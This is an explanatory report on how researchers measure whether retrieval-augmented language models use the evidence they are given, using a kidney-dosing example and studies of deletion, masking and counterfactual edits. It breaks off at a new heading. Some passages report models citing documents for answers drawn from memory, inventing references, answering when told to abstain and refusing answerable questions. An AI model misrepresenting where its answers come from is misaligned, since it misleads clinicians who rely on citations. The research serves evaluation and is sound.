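# Detecting when retrieval-augmented models stop relying on the evidence they are given

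## What it means for an answer to depend on retrieved evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to answer questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A search system fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Developers use RAG to give models newer or more specialised information than their training data contains, and to give readers sources for checking the answers. Neither benefit is guaranteed, because a model can receive the right document, cite it, and still give the same answer it would have given without it.

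### Three steps and two sources

*A Survey of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023) divides retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) into retrieval, augmentation and generation. Before any question arrives, software cuts the library into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. At retrieval, it converts the question the same way and fetches the passages with the closest numbers. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang fetched three passages per question in *RAG-X* (2026), a framework for diagnosing errors in medical RAG. Kim, Sohn and colleagues fetched sixteen in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), from a library of PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. At augmentation, the software pastes the passages into the prompt beside the question, usually with an instruction to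 answer from them and cite them. The model then generates the answer.

A failed search looks much like a successful one. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a web cache reports a miss when a page is absent, but a semantic search returns its closest passages even if the answer isn't in the library. Misses are common in medicine. Medical experts working with Kim and colleagues judged only 21.8% of the retrieved passages relevant, and for 31% of 200 questions they judged none of the sixteen retrieved passages relevant.

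The model can therefore draw on both the evidence, meaning the text in the prompt, and its prior knowledge, meaning whatever it can produce from its weights alone (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Prior knowledge is also called "parametric" knowledge. To find out what it contains, researchers ask the model the same question with no documents and record its response, known as the closed-book answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) does this by prompting the model to answer "using your own knowledge only".

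Models often answer correctly without retrieved documents. Sivakumar and colleagues tested three small models on 59 questions about US preventive-care guidelines. The models got 33 to 50% right with no documents and 54 to 71% right with retrieval. For many of these questions, a right answer therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the documents.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

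In an invented example, a clinician asks a RAG tool how much of a drug to give a patient whose eGFR is 25. The eGFR estimates from a blood test how fast the kidneys filter, and a value under 30 means severely reduced function. The usual dose is 500 mg twice a day. The current guideline halves each dose to 250 mg for anyone with an eGFR below 30, but the previous edition recommended the full dose for an eGFR as low as 15.

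An answer is correct if it matches current medical knowledge, which here means 250 mg. It is faithful if its claims agree with the evidence in the prompt, whatever caused the agreement. Its citation is valid if the cited document supports the claim. Its evidence dependence is the extent to which it would change if the evidence changed. Researchers can test this by editing the guideline to read 125 mg, asking again, and checking whether the dose in the answer changes. They can also quantify the change.

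| Document in the prompt | Answer | Correct | Faithful | Valid citation | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current guideline | 250 mg, taken from the guideline | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Current guideline | 250 mg, from prior knowledge | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Page on the drug with no kidney dose | 250 mg, from prior knowledge | yes | no | no | no |
| Superseded guideline | 500 mg, taken from the guideline | no | yes | yes | yes |
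| Current guideline | 500 mg, from outdated prior knowledge | no | no | no | no |

The clinician sees identical text in the top two rows, with the same dose and the same citation. When the 250 mg comes from the model's prior knowledge, the answer is faithful to the guideline only by coincidence. If a revision changes the dose and the model keeps answering from its weights, the tool moves from the second row to the last without any change in its behaviour.

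The literature uses some of these words differently. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use "citation correctness" for what the table calls a valid citation, and reserve "citation faithfulness" for a valid citation that also had a causal effect on the statement. They use "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that fits. In their example, a model that already has "Berlin" in its weights as the capital of Germany may cite a document naming Berlin as the capital, which is a valid citation for the wrong reason, or a document about Berlin's night-life, which is not a valid citation.

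They also tested whether this happens. They took short phrases that Command R+, a model built for RAG, had attributed to one document, and inserted them into other documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. A few matching words can therefore be enough to make the model cite a document. The 57% covers only altered documents of the second kind, so it isn't the share of all citations that are post-rationalised.

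Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a test similar to the 125 mg edit. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original value, so those claims came from memory. In the four larger models of the six, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages, so readers could infer almost nothing from a citation about where a claim came from. The exact rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

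Showing that a model could have answered without the documents also doesn't settle whether its answer depended on them. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims whose value one of their models could produce with no documents, yet the model followed the edited passage in 191 of them. Looking inside the model doesn't easily settle the question either. Attention components control how strongly each part of the input affects the next word, but *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that one such component still focused on the altered answer in the document when the model was answering from memory.

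An answer can depend on retrieved evidence and still be poor, as the row with the superseded guideline illustrates. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, warns that outdated or misleading passages affect answers and create "a false sense of factuality". *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) adds misleading text to questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly without retrieved text. With ordinary RAG prompting, the model's accuracy on three such tests fell to between 20 and 32%.

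### What a model can do when the evidence fails

Suppose the search returns a page about the drug's use in pregnancy, with nothing on kidney disease. The model can abstain, replying that the documents don't give the dose. It can give its closed-book answer, 250 or 500 mg depending on what it learned in training. It can invent support, attributing a dose to a guideline that doesn't exist. Or it can follow the irrelevant text and report the dose for pregnancy.

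Designers of clinical tools usually want a model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. *FDARxBench* (2026), a set of test questions on US drug labels, measures safe refusal, among other things. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered 40.0 to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Some also refused when the evidence was good, in up to 29.7% of cases, so abstaining more often does not necessarily make a tool better.

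Closed-book answering is easiest to see when the answer is missing from the library. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, found 18 such questions in a set of 1,000 and put each one three times to three commercial systems, including one made by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. Google's system answered in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were correct, and an ordinary accuracy score would have counted them as successes. The researchers count all these answers, right or wrong, as "grounding violations" and attribute most of them to prior knowledge. That is very plausible for the correct answers but less certain for the wrong ones, some of which may have come from an off-topic passage.

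Kim and colleagues saw both of the remaining responses. Of the references GPT-4o gave, 11.1% matched no retrieved passage, compared with 34.5% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers searched for a sample of these unmatched references and could not verify the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The models also used irrelevant text. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B worked them into its answer. In another case, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but did not address dose safety.

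Of the four responses, only the closed-book answer is always reversion to prior knowledge, because reversion means giving the answer the model would have given with no documents. An abstention contains no dose to compare with that answer. A model that reports the pregnancy dose still depends on its evidence, since a different page would have produced a different number. Invented support is harder to classify because the made-up reference also comes from the model's weights, but the dose beside it may or may not be the closed-book answer. If it is, the model has both reverted and fabricated a source.

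Scoring schemes often don't separate these cases. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorts responses into correct, abstain and hallucinate, so an answer that doesn't rely on the evidence counts as correct if it happens to be right, and is grouped with errors copied from bad text if it is wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues separate the cases better by checking whether the retrieved passages contained the answer and whether a second model judged that the response adhered to them. For their best system, 29 of the 59 preventive-care questions met both conditions. Another 20 got a high adherence rating although the passages lacked the answer, and the researchers call these lucky guesses. Some of the 20 may not have been correct, however. Only about 42 of the 59 answers were, so at least seven of the 49 with high adherence ratings must have been wrong.

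### Why the source matters in medicine

Medical guidance changes constantly, often in the way the invented case describes. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to clinical guideline recommendations, of which 152 changed a dose or schedule and 116 changed a threshold. A model that answers from its weights instead of the retrieved evidence may give the old dose. Its weights may contain no information about a drug approved after its training ended.

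In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that models' accuracy declined gradually as medical guidelines got newer, with no sharp cutoff at the date when training ended. The decline may be gradual because newer guidance appears less often in the training text. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions that offered both the current and an outdated recommendation. Without retrieval, GPT-5 chose the current one 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. A hospital therefore can't tell from a model's training date which of its answers are outdated.

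The knowledge stored in a model's weights may also be biased. *LABEL* (2026) finds that general prose names a drug's benefits about twice as often as its contraindications, that official US labels have no such imbalance, and that language models follow the general prose. Because the study covered contraindications and used a multiple-choice test, it is only a guess that kidney dosing is affected in the same way.

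Putting the new guideline in the prompt helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues gave fourteen models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully reflected it in its recommendation in only 77.9%. This is weaker evidence of reversion than it looks, because the old recommendation was also in the prompt, so leftovers from it need not have come from the weights. Many of the failures the researchers describe were also omitted details.

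Citations make people less likely to notice when a model has not relied on the evidence it was given. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a confident rationale can hide an outdated recommendation by presenting evidence that was valid under earlier standards. Even when the citation is valid, it supports only the answer at hand. If a model cites a guideline for a 250 mg dose and the guideline does give 250 mg, a clinician who checks it seems to have good grounds for that prescription, however the model arrived at the number. But the clinician cannot infer that the tool will follow the guideline next time, and someone who has checked twenty good citations will probably stop checking.

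Relying on prior knowledge does the patient no harm when that knowledge is correct and current, and it can work better than a poor search. In tests by Kim and colleagues, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on published clinical cases by 5.0 percentage points. They suggest that strong models already hold much of the established knowledge in the usual medical libraries, so the retrieved passages add little and can still mislead. They also note that their benchmarks rarely include the material for which medicine most needs retrieval: recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and the patient's records. A model may well have learned a drug's usual dose in training, but it has to get a particular patient's eGFR from the prompt.

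## How dependence on evidence is measured

A simple test of dependence is to edit the guideline to read 125 mg and ask the model again. The researcher keeps the question, the instructions and the decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word) fixed, so that only the evidence differs between the runs. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, they depended on the evidence. The test needs no access to the model's internals.

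One changed answer proves little, because most models pick words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers therefore ask the same question many times with each version of the evidence and compare how often each answer appears. A convenient measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's frequencies under the two versions. It is 0 when the frequencies match exactly and 1 when the two versions produce no answers in common. If only two answers are possible, it equals the absolute difference in either answer's frequency between the two versions.

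Many published experiments turn off random sampling, record one answer per question, and average over hundreds of questions. This measures how much a model depends on evidence across a test set, but gives little information about any particular question.

### The dependence curve and the reversion point

A researcher can remove the evidence in steps, measure the distance at each step, and plot the distances against the amount removed. In this report, "dependence curve" means that plot, and "reversion point" means the degradation level from which a researcher can no longer distinguish the answers from closed-book ones. Neither is an established term.

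In an invented example, a clinician asks a RAG tool how to dose a drug for a patient with an eGFR of 25, and the prompt includes the current guideline. The model answers "reduce the dose" in 95% of samples when the guideline is intact and in 20% when it is removed (closed-book). In the remaining samples, it recommends the full dose.

| Evidence removed | Samples answering "reduce the dose" | Distance from the closed-book answer |
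|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 90% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 30% | 0.10 |
| All (closed-book) | 20% | 0 |

Whether a gap of 0.10 counts as a difference depends on the number of samples. With 20 samples per level and a true rate of 20% in both conditions, the gap between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so chance can easily produce gaps of up to about 0.25. The gap of 0.50 at the halfway mark is well above that and the gap of 0.10 is well below it, so reversion first appears at 75%.

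With 300 samples per level, however, a true gap of 0.10 would usually be detectable, and the reversion point would move beyond 75%. The reversion point therefore depends partly on the number of samples. Researchers can limit this problem by deciding in advance the smallest difference that would matter to a patient, then taking enough samples to rule out anything larger.

Abstentions should be counted separately. If the tool starts replying that the documents don't give a dose, its answers differ more from the closed-book ones, even though it is no longer getting a dose from the guideline. The wording of the closed-book prompt also matters, because models tend to abstain more when told to answer only from the documents. A model given that instruction but no documents may refuse to answer a question it could have answered from memory.

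The method cannot measure dependence on the evidence when the closed-book answer already matches it. If the model learned the current guideline in training and outputs "reduce the dose" 95% of the time without any documents, the distance is zero at every level, whether or not the model is using the supplied guideline.

Counterfactual evidence avoids this problem. *RAG-Stress* (2026) edits one assertion in a passage so that it supports a specific wrong answer of the same type, then measures how often models that answered correctly without retrieved text switch to that wrong answer. Counting only switches to that answer excludes errors caused by general confusion. In the example, the researcher would edit the guideline to recommend the full dose. If the probability of "reduce the dose" fell from 95% to 10%, the distance would be 0.85, and the answer would clearly depend on the text.

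### An earlier formal account

The idea of comparing answer distributions with and without a text is older than these working names. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined the persuasion score of a context *c* for a question *q* as

persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ],

where the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the context changes nothing, and it grows as the context makes the model give answers it would rarely have given otherwise. In the dosing example, the scores at the four levels of evidence would be 1.34, 1.15, 0.58 and 0.03 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

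Unlike the total variation distance, the score takes account of surprise. However, its formula divides by zero if an answer appears with the evidence but never among 20 closed-book samples. The total variation distance always stays between 0 and 1.

Du and colleagues also define a susceptibility score, which measures how easily context influences a model's answer to a given question. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts, weighted by the probability of each context. This equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is the average amount by which seeing a context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. A score of zero means that no context affects the answer.

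Both scores were computed for six Pythia models, a family of small open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The questions covered 122 types of fact, such as a country's official language, and asked about both real and made-up entities. Contexts that mentioned the entity were significantly more persuasive than those that didn't for 95 to 100% of the open question types, depending on the model. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were significantly less susceptible to context for real entities than for made-up ones in 73 of the 122 types. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for facts that appeared more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

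This suggests that a model has no single reversion point. It may keep relying on a damaged document about an obscure drug, because it has little other information about that drug, but stop relying on an equally damaged document about a common one. Averaging a tool's reversion point over many drugs would hide this difference.

The evidence for the persuasion score is mixed. Contexts whose answer the model adopted should score higher than those that left its answer unchanged, but they scored significantly higher for only 59% of the open question types and 34% of the yes-or-no ones. One reason may be that Du and colleagues looked only at the probabilities for the next token, the first word or word fragment the model would produce. They acknowledge that this signal is noisy when two competing answers begin the same way, as "250 mg" and "250 micrograms" do.

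### Xia's four conditions

Persuasion and total variation measure how much answers move, whether or not they improve. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, asks how much of the benefit that evidence could provide a model actually obtains. The protocol puts each question to the same model under four conditions:

- no evidence, which gives the closed-book score
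- the full context, a long text with the relevant passages somewhere in it
- retrieved evidence, a few passages picked by a search
- ideal evidence, only the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer

Xia scores the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1, and calculates

ratio = (score with context − score without evidence) / (score with ideal evidence − score without evidence).

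A ratio near 1 means the model got nearly all the benefit of the ideal evidence, and a ratio near 0 means the context hardly helped. On HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.241 with no evidence, 0.733 with the full context and 0.767 with ideal evidence. The full context raised the score by 0.492 out of a possible 0.526, a ratio of 0.94. Xia reports a slightly lower figure, 0.906, because it averages the ratios of separate groups of questions.

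Xia argues that all three scores in the formula are necessary, and simple examples support this. If two systems both score 0.60 with context, but one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the first gained far more from the evidence. If two other systems both gain 0.30, but ideal evidence would have gained them 0.40 and 0.80, the first obtained three quarters of the available benefit and the second less than half. A measure of search quality can't replace any of these scores, because a model can receive the right passage and still answer wrongly.

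The formula is meaningful only if ideal evidence raises the score above its closed-book level, so Xia excludes groups of questions where it does not. For the three main models, this removed 9 or 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups. All the removed groups consisted of comparison questions, on which the models scored about 0.70 to 0.78 closed-book and no better with ideal evidence. This is the same limitation as in the dosing example. After these exclusions, the ratio describes only questions on which evidence can help, so Xia also reports ordinary scores for all questions.

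*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) calculates a model's uncertainty from the probability it assigns to the correct answer, then divides the reduction in uncertainty from adding a document by the closed-book uncertainty. The result can be extreme when the closed-book uncertainty is positive but tiny. If a model gives each token of the correct answer a probability of 99.99% closed-book and a document lowers this to 90%, the metric is roughly −1,000. For GPT-4o-mini, the metric averaged −7,779. Limiting each value to between 0 and 1 before averaging gave 0.777, which looks reassuring but hides every case in which the document made the model less certain.

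Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters and collected 18,000 answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA, and a synthetic set about invented facts. The search picked three passages by matching words.

| Model | Synthetic: full context / retrieved | HotpotQA: full context / retrieved | 2WikiMultiHopQA: full context / retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.583 / 0.981 | 0.906 / 0.639 | 0.610 / 0.381 |
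| Qwen3-14B | 0.535 / 0.994 | 0.787 / 0.557 | 0.534 / 0.367 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.515 / 0.842 | 0.719 / 0.536 | 0.369 / 0.215 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.760 / 0.938 | 0.742 / 0.568 | 0.371 / 0.254 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.625 / 0.996 | 0.809 / 0.539 | 0.596 / 0.308 |

On the synthetic questions, every model did much better with a few retrieved passages than with the full text. On the Wikipedia questions, the full text worked better, probably because the search often missed one of the passages the answer required. Searches that fetched sixteen passages and took meaning into account narrowed the gap, and nearly closed it for Gemma3-12B on 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.369 against 0.362). A poor search can therefore cause a low ratio with retrieved evidence, even if the model reads everything it receives.

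A model can score higher with retrieved passages than with ideal evidence. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.975 on the synthetic questions with retrieved passages and 0.903 with ideal evidence, perhaps because the retrieved passages included helpful neighbouring text. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for scientific questions with a system that searches repeatedly. It also measures the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory but gets wrong when retrieval is on. If a group of questions has enough of these errors, its ratio in Xia's formula is negative.

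A more basic limitation is that the ratio measures correctness, so a model that faithfully follows a superseded guideline gets a low score. When the ratio is near zero, the model may have reverted to its closed-book answer, copied a wrong passage or made some other mistake. The ratio can't distinguish these failures on the synthetic questions because the closed-book scores were almost zero. Finding a reversion point requires comparing the answers themselves with the closed-book answers.

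### Ways to degrade the evidence

A degradation level of 50% can mean very different things. The researcher may have removed half of a guideline's words, which may or may not have included the kidney dose, or kept every word and surrounded the guideline with other text.

| Method | What the model receives | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Fewer passages or sentences | What remains may repeat the deleted fact |
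| Truncation | The text up to a cut-off | The result depends on where the fact was |
| Masking | The same text with some words blanked out | The placeholder can affect the answer |
| Dilution | All the evidence plus growing amounts of filler | The model may fail to find a fact it would have used |
| Random documents | Irrelevant text of similar length | The model may copy something from it |
| Counterfactual edits | Text that supports a different answer | The model may reject an edit because it is implausible |

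Deleting evidence is the most direct way to measure a model's dependence on it. Researchers have done this step by step with oncology abstracts. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) deleted one retrieved passage at a time, usually one the model said it had used. On 200 HotpotQA questions, this lowered Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 58.5% to 28.5%, not far above the 22% it reached with no passages. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell less, from 69% to 48% on 100 questions.

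Single deletions can miss dependence when two passages support the same answer. For 51 questions with at least two supporting passages, Jain and Vedam deleted each passage separately and then both together. The average F1 score fell by 0.205 and 0.186 for the single deletions and by 0.493 when both were deleted. In 13.7% of cases, neither deletion alone harmed the answer, but deleting both made it wrong. A dependence curve for such a question would stay flat and then drop suddenly, and a researcher who stopped after one deletion would wrongly conclude that the model was answering from memory.

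Deleting a document can also make the model's answer less probable without changing its wording. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) therefore takes an answer the model has already written, deletes a document, and calculates how much less probable each token of that answer becomes. The remaining documents keep their original labels so renumbered citations can't cause the drop. The method needs no repeated sampling, but it needs access to the model's probabilities.

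Truncation is simple to carry out, but its results are hard to interpret because they depend on where the answer appears in the document. If a guideline gives the kidney dose in its last line, the first cut from the end removes it, but if the dose is in the first line, it remains until almost nothing is left. The same model would seem to stop relying on the guideline early in the first case and late in the second.

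Masking keeps the length and layout of the text, but the choice of placeholder can determine the result. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, studied systems in which one model rewrites the retrieved passages before another answers from them. To test whether rewriting helps for any reason other than making the correct answer easy to find, they masked that answer in the rewritten text. On 2WikiMultihopQA with the conventional mask marker, the F1 score was still 4.12 points (on a scale of 100) above the score with the original passages, which suggested some other benefit. With four other placeholders, including the word "thing" and a row of hash signs, the score was 3.33 to 7.81 points below that of the original passages, so the apparent benefit came largely from the marker.

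Their main experiment has a better design, comparing each text with the correct answer masked to a placebo version with an equally long random span masked. In all twelve comparisons, masking the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did. Because both versions contain the same marker, most of its effect cancels out. The design still misses paraphrases. If the guideline also says "half the usual dose", for example, masking "250 mg" removes very little of the evidence.

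Dilution adds other text to the context but leaves the evidence unchanged. Xia varied the length of the synthetic texts from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and measured the ratio for the full context.

| Model | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.307 | 0.157 |

The smooth decline in the average dependence curve is misleading because it hides how much Qwen3-14B's use of the evidence depended on where the evidence was in the text. At 32,000 tokens, the model had a ratio of 0 when the evidence was anywhere in the first 80% of the text, 0.504 when it was in the next tenth, and 1.000 when it was in the last tenth.

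The numbers are also suspiciously regular. From 8,000 tokens on, the ratio roughly halves whenever the length doubles, and the three models nearly coincide. This would happen if only about the last 5,000 tokens reached the models. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so this should not have occurred, and the models may instead favour recent text. But until someone checks how much text each model received, truncation could still explain the whole curve. By contrast, Or placed the evidence in the middle of irrelevant text and found almost no effect, with success rates falling by less than one percentage point in all four models.

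Replacing a deleted passage with a random document keeps the prompt about the same length, which separates the effect of losing the evidence from the effect of a shorter prompt. Jain and Vedam compared three kinds of replacement: a random passage, one similar to the question and one similar to the deleted passage. Accuracy was 35.4% with each. The sample was only about 99 questions, but for this model, losing the passage seems to have mattered much more than what replaced it.

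Adding a second copy of a passage left accuracy unchanged at 58.5%, although the model's stated confidence and the passages it listed as used shifted slightly. A harmless change like this is a useful baseline because it shows how much a model's output varies when no evidence is lost.

Counterfactual edits solve the problem of matching closed-book answers, but they measure something slightly different because the edited document contradicts what the model learned in training. Removing a passage creates no such conflict. A model might follow an ordinary guideline but not an edited one that recommends fifty times the usual dose.

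### Deletion curves and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

Stepwise removal comes from research on image classifiers, which assign labels like "dog" to photographs. Attribution methods produce heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most for the label. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) tests these heatmaps by destroying image regions one after another and recording the classifier's score. If the heatmap is good, the score should fall quickly when the most relevant regions are destroyed first and slowly when the least relevant are destroyed first. The area between the two score curves measures the heatmap's quality, but it also depends on the classifier and on how the regions are destroyed.

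A dependence curve uses the same procedure to test the model instead of the heatmap, and the order of removal matters just as much. The tool reverts almost at once if a researcher deletes the passage with the kidney dose first, but it seems very robust if that passage is deleted last. A reversion point is therefore hard to interpret without the order of removal.

The image research also produced the main objection to the method. A classifier may fail on a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out because the picture looks like nothing it saw in training, and not because the picture lacks information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a uniform colour. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new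 classifiers trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed was evidently still there, and the original classifier couldn't use it.

Hooker and colleagues retrain the model at every level of damage to the data. They generated 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, which nobody could do for a commercial language model. They concede that the retrained model is not the one whose behaviour was in question. This makes the method unsuitable for a clinical tool, where the aim is to test the model in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers retraining one of the more defensible approaches, but notes that the computation it requires has kept it to small experiments.

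Retraining also has technical problems. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), the shape or position of the blanked region can reveal the answer to a retrained model. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the removed pixels from the information in the mask and offers a test that doesn't require retraining. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both this test and the retraining test are biased in favour of blurry heatmaps. Masking text can leak information in a similar way. For example, a guideline that reads "if the eGFR is below 30, give [blank] instead of 500 mg" still reveals to the model that the usual dose is wrong.

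Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) restate the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a trained model changes its answer after an edit to the input, the edit caused the change, even if the edited input is strange. But training never taught the model what to do with a strange input, so the answer partly reflects accidents such as the model's random initial weights. It is therefore a mistake to read the result as a fact about what the model learned. In dependence curves, an arbitrary response to damaged text can resemble the closed-book answer and pass for reversion, or differ from it and hide reversion.

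Hase and colleagues propose including damaged texts in the original training. This made their classifiers up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on damaged inputs, but 0.7 points less accurate on normal ones. A developer could do the same for a clinical model, but an outside evaluator couldn't.

Replacing the removed material with something natural is more practical. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, fills the gaps in images from the surrounding pixels. For text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had a second language model rewrite the important words so that the sentence stayed fluent (*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, 2024). They counted an input as unfamiliar if the model under test gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters,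 93 to 98% of masked sentences were unfamiliar, compared with 20 to 81% of sentences with words erased and about 1 to 11% of rewritten sentences.

The ranking depends on the model. Hase and colleagues found masking to be among the least disruptive methods, but they tested BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in masked words. Most current chat models are trained to predict the next word and have had much less exposure to masks. After Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned their model for the task, almost none of the damaged sentences were unfamiliar to it, whichever method they used.

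The objection is therefore strong against curves made by masking individual words, but much weaker against curves made by removing or swapping whole passages. A RAG system routinely receives varying numbers of passages, many of them irrelevant, as the medical experts working with Kim and colleagues found. A prompt without the kidney passage looks like the result of a poor search, and a hospital would want to know how the model responds to that.

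## Experiments that remove evidence

Reports of medical trials are a convenient way to test whether a model uses the evidence it is given, because each trial has a definite outcome and the report usually states it in a sentence or two. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models the titles and abstracts of 250 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial had succeeded, then asked again with less of the text.

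Seven major journals published the trials from 2005 to 2023. A trial was positive if it met its primary endpoint, the main measure of success its designers had chosen in advance. There were 146 positive trials and 104 negative ones, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time. The models, all from late 2025, had to reply with one word, "positive" or "negative".

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
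|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract with the outcome reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, plus the article's real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The first three rows give the share of answers that matched the real outcome, and the last two rows give the share that matched the reversed outcome.

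With titles alone, the models scored a surprisingly high 79 to 88%. When the researchers later reversed the outcomes, they had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles, so very few titles can have stated a result. A model that read those 13 correctly and answered "positive" to all the others would score about 61%. The rest must come from weaker hints, such as the type of drug, or from what the models remember about well-known trials. For a clinical tool, this condition is the closest of the five to a closed-book question, since a clinician's question normally names the drug and the disease.

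A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for an article and contains no statement about the outcome. With the DOI alone, only GPT-5.2 clearly beat the 58.4% baseline, since the 95% confidence intervals for the other two models run from 57 to 69%. But that baseline is hard to beat for a model that doesn't know most of the trials are positive. A fairer check is whether the models answered "positive" more often when the trial was positive. GPT-5.2 did so for 76% of the positive trials and 45% of the negative ones, Gemini for 55% and 25%, and Claude for 63% and 37%. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the codes carry some information about the outcome.

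It isn't clear what information the models get from a DOI. They may have learned in training which article each DOI belongs to. They may also have picked up a pattern, because parts of a DOI can reveal the publisher, journal and year, and leading journals slightly favour positive trials. Windisch and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by swapping DOIs between trials, or by inventing DOIs with the same prefix and year.

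The last two conditions used abstracts edited to reverse the reported outcome, with as little else changed as possible. The models followed the edited text 96 to 99% of the time. Adding the real DOI, which might have reminded the models of the true outcome, made no difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered the other two models' rates by about one percentage point each. That is two or three trials out of 250 in a single run with random sampling on, so it may be noise. GPT-5.2 also did slightly better on the edited abstracts than on the real ones. Real abstracts don't always say which endpoint was primary, and the edits may have made the outcome plainer. If so, these rates describe how well models follow an unusually clear statement.

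Removing evidence can understate how much a model relies on it when the model's prior knowledge matches the evidence. For example, Gemini's score fell by only 8 points when the abstract was removed, yet it followed the reversed abstracts 98% of the time.

The experiment also differs from how a retrieval tool would work in a hospital. The researchers supplied each text directly, with no search and no competing documents. They required a one-word answer, so a model that received only a code could not reply that it couldn't tell. Because they did not measure abstention, the results show what the models guess when forced to answer, but not how often they would guess if allowed to decline.

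### Replacing the right document with an irrelevant one

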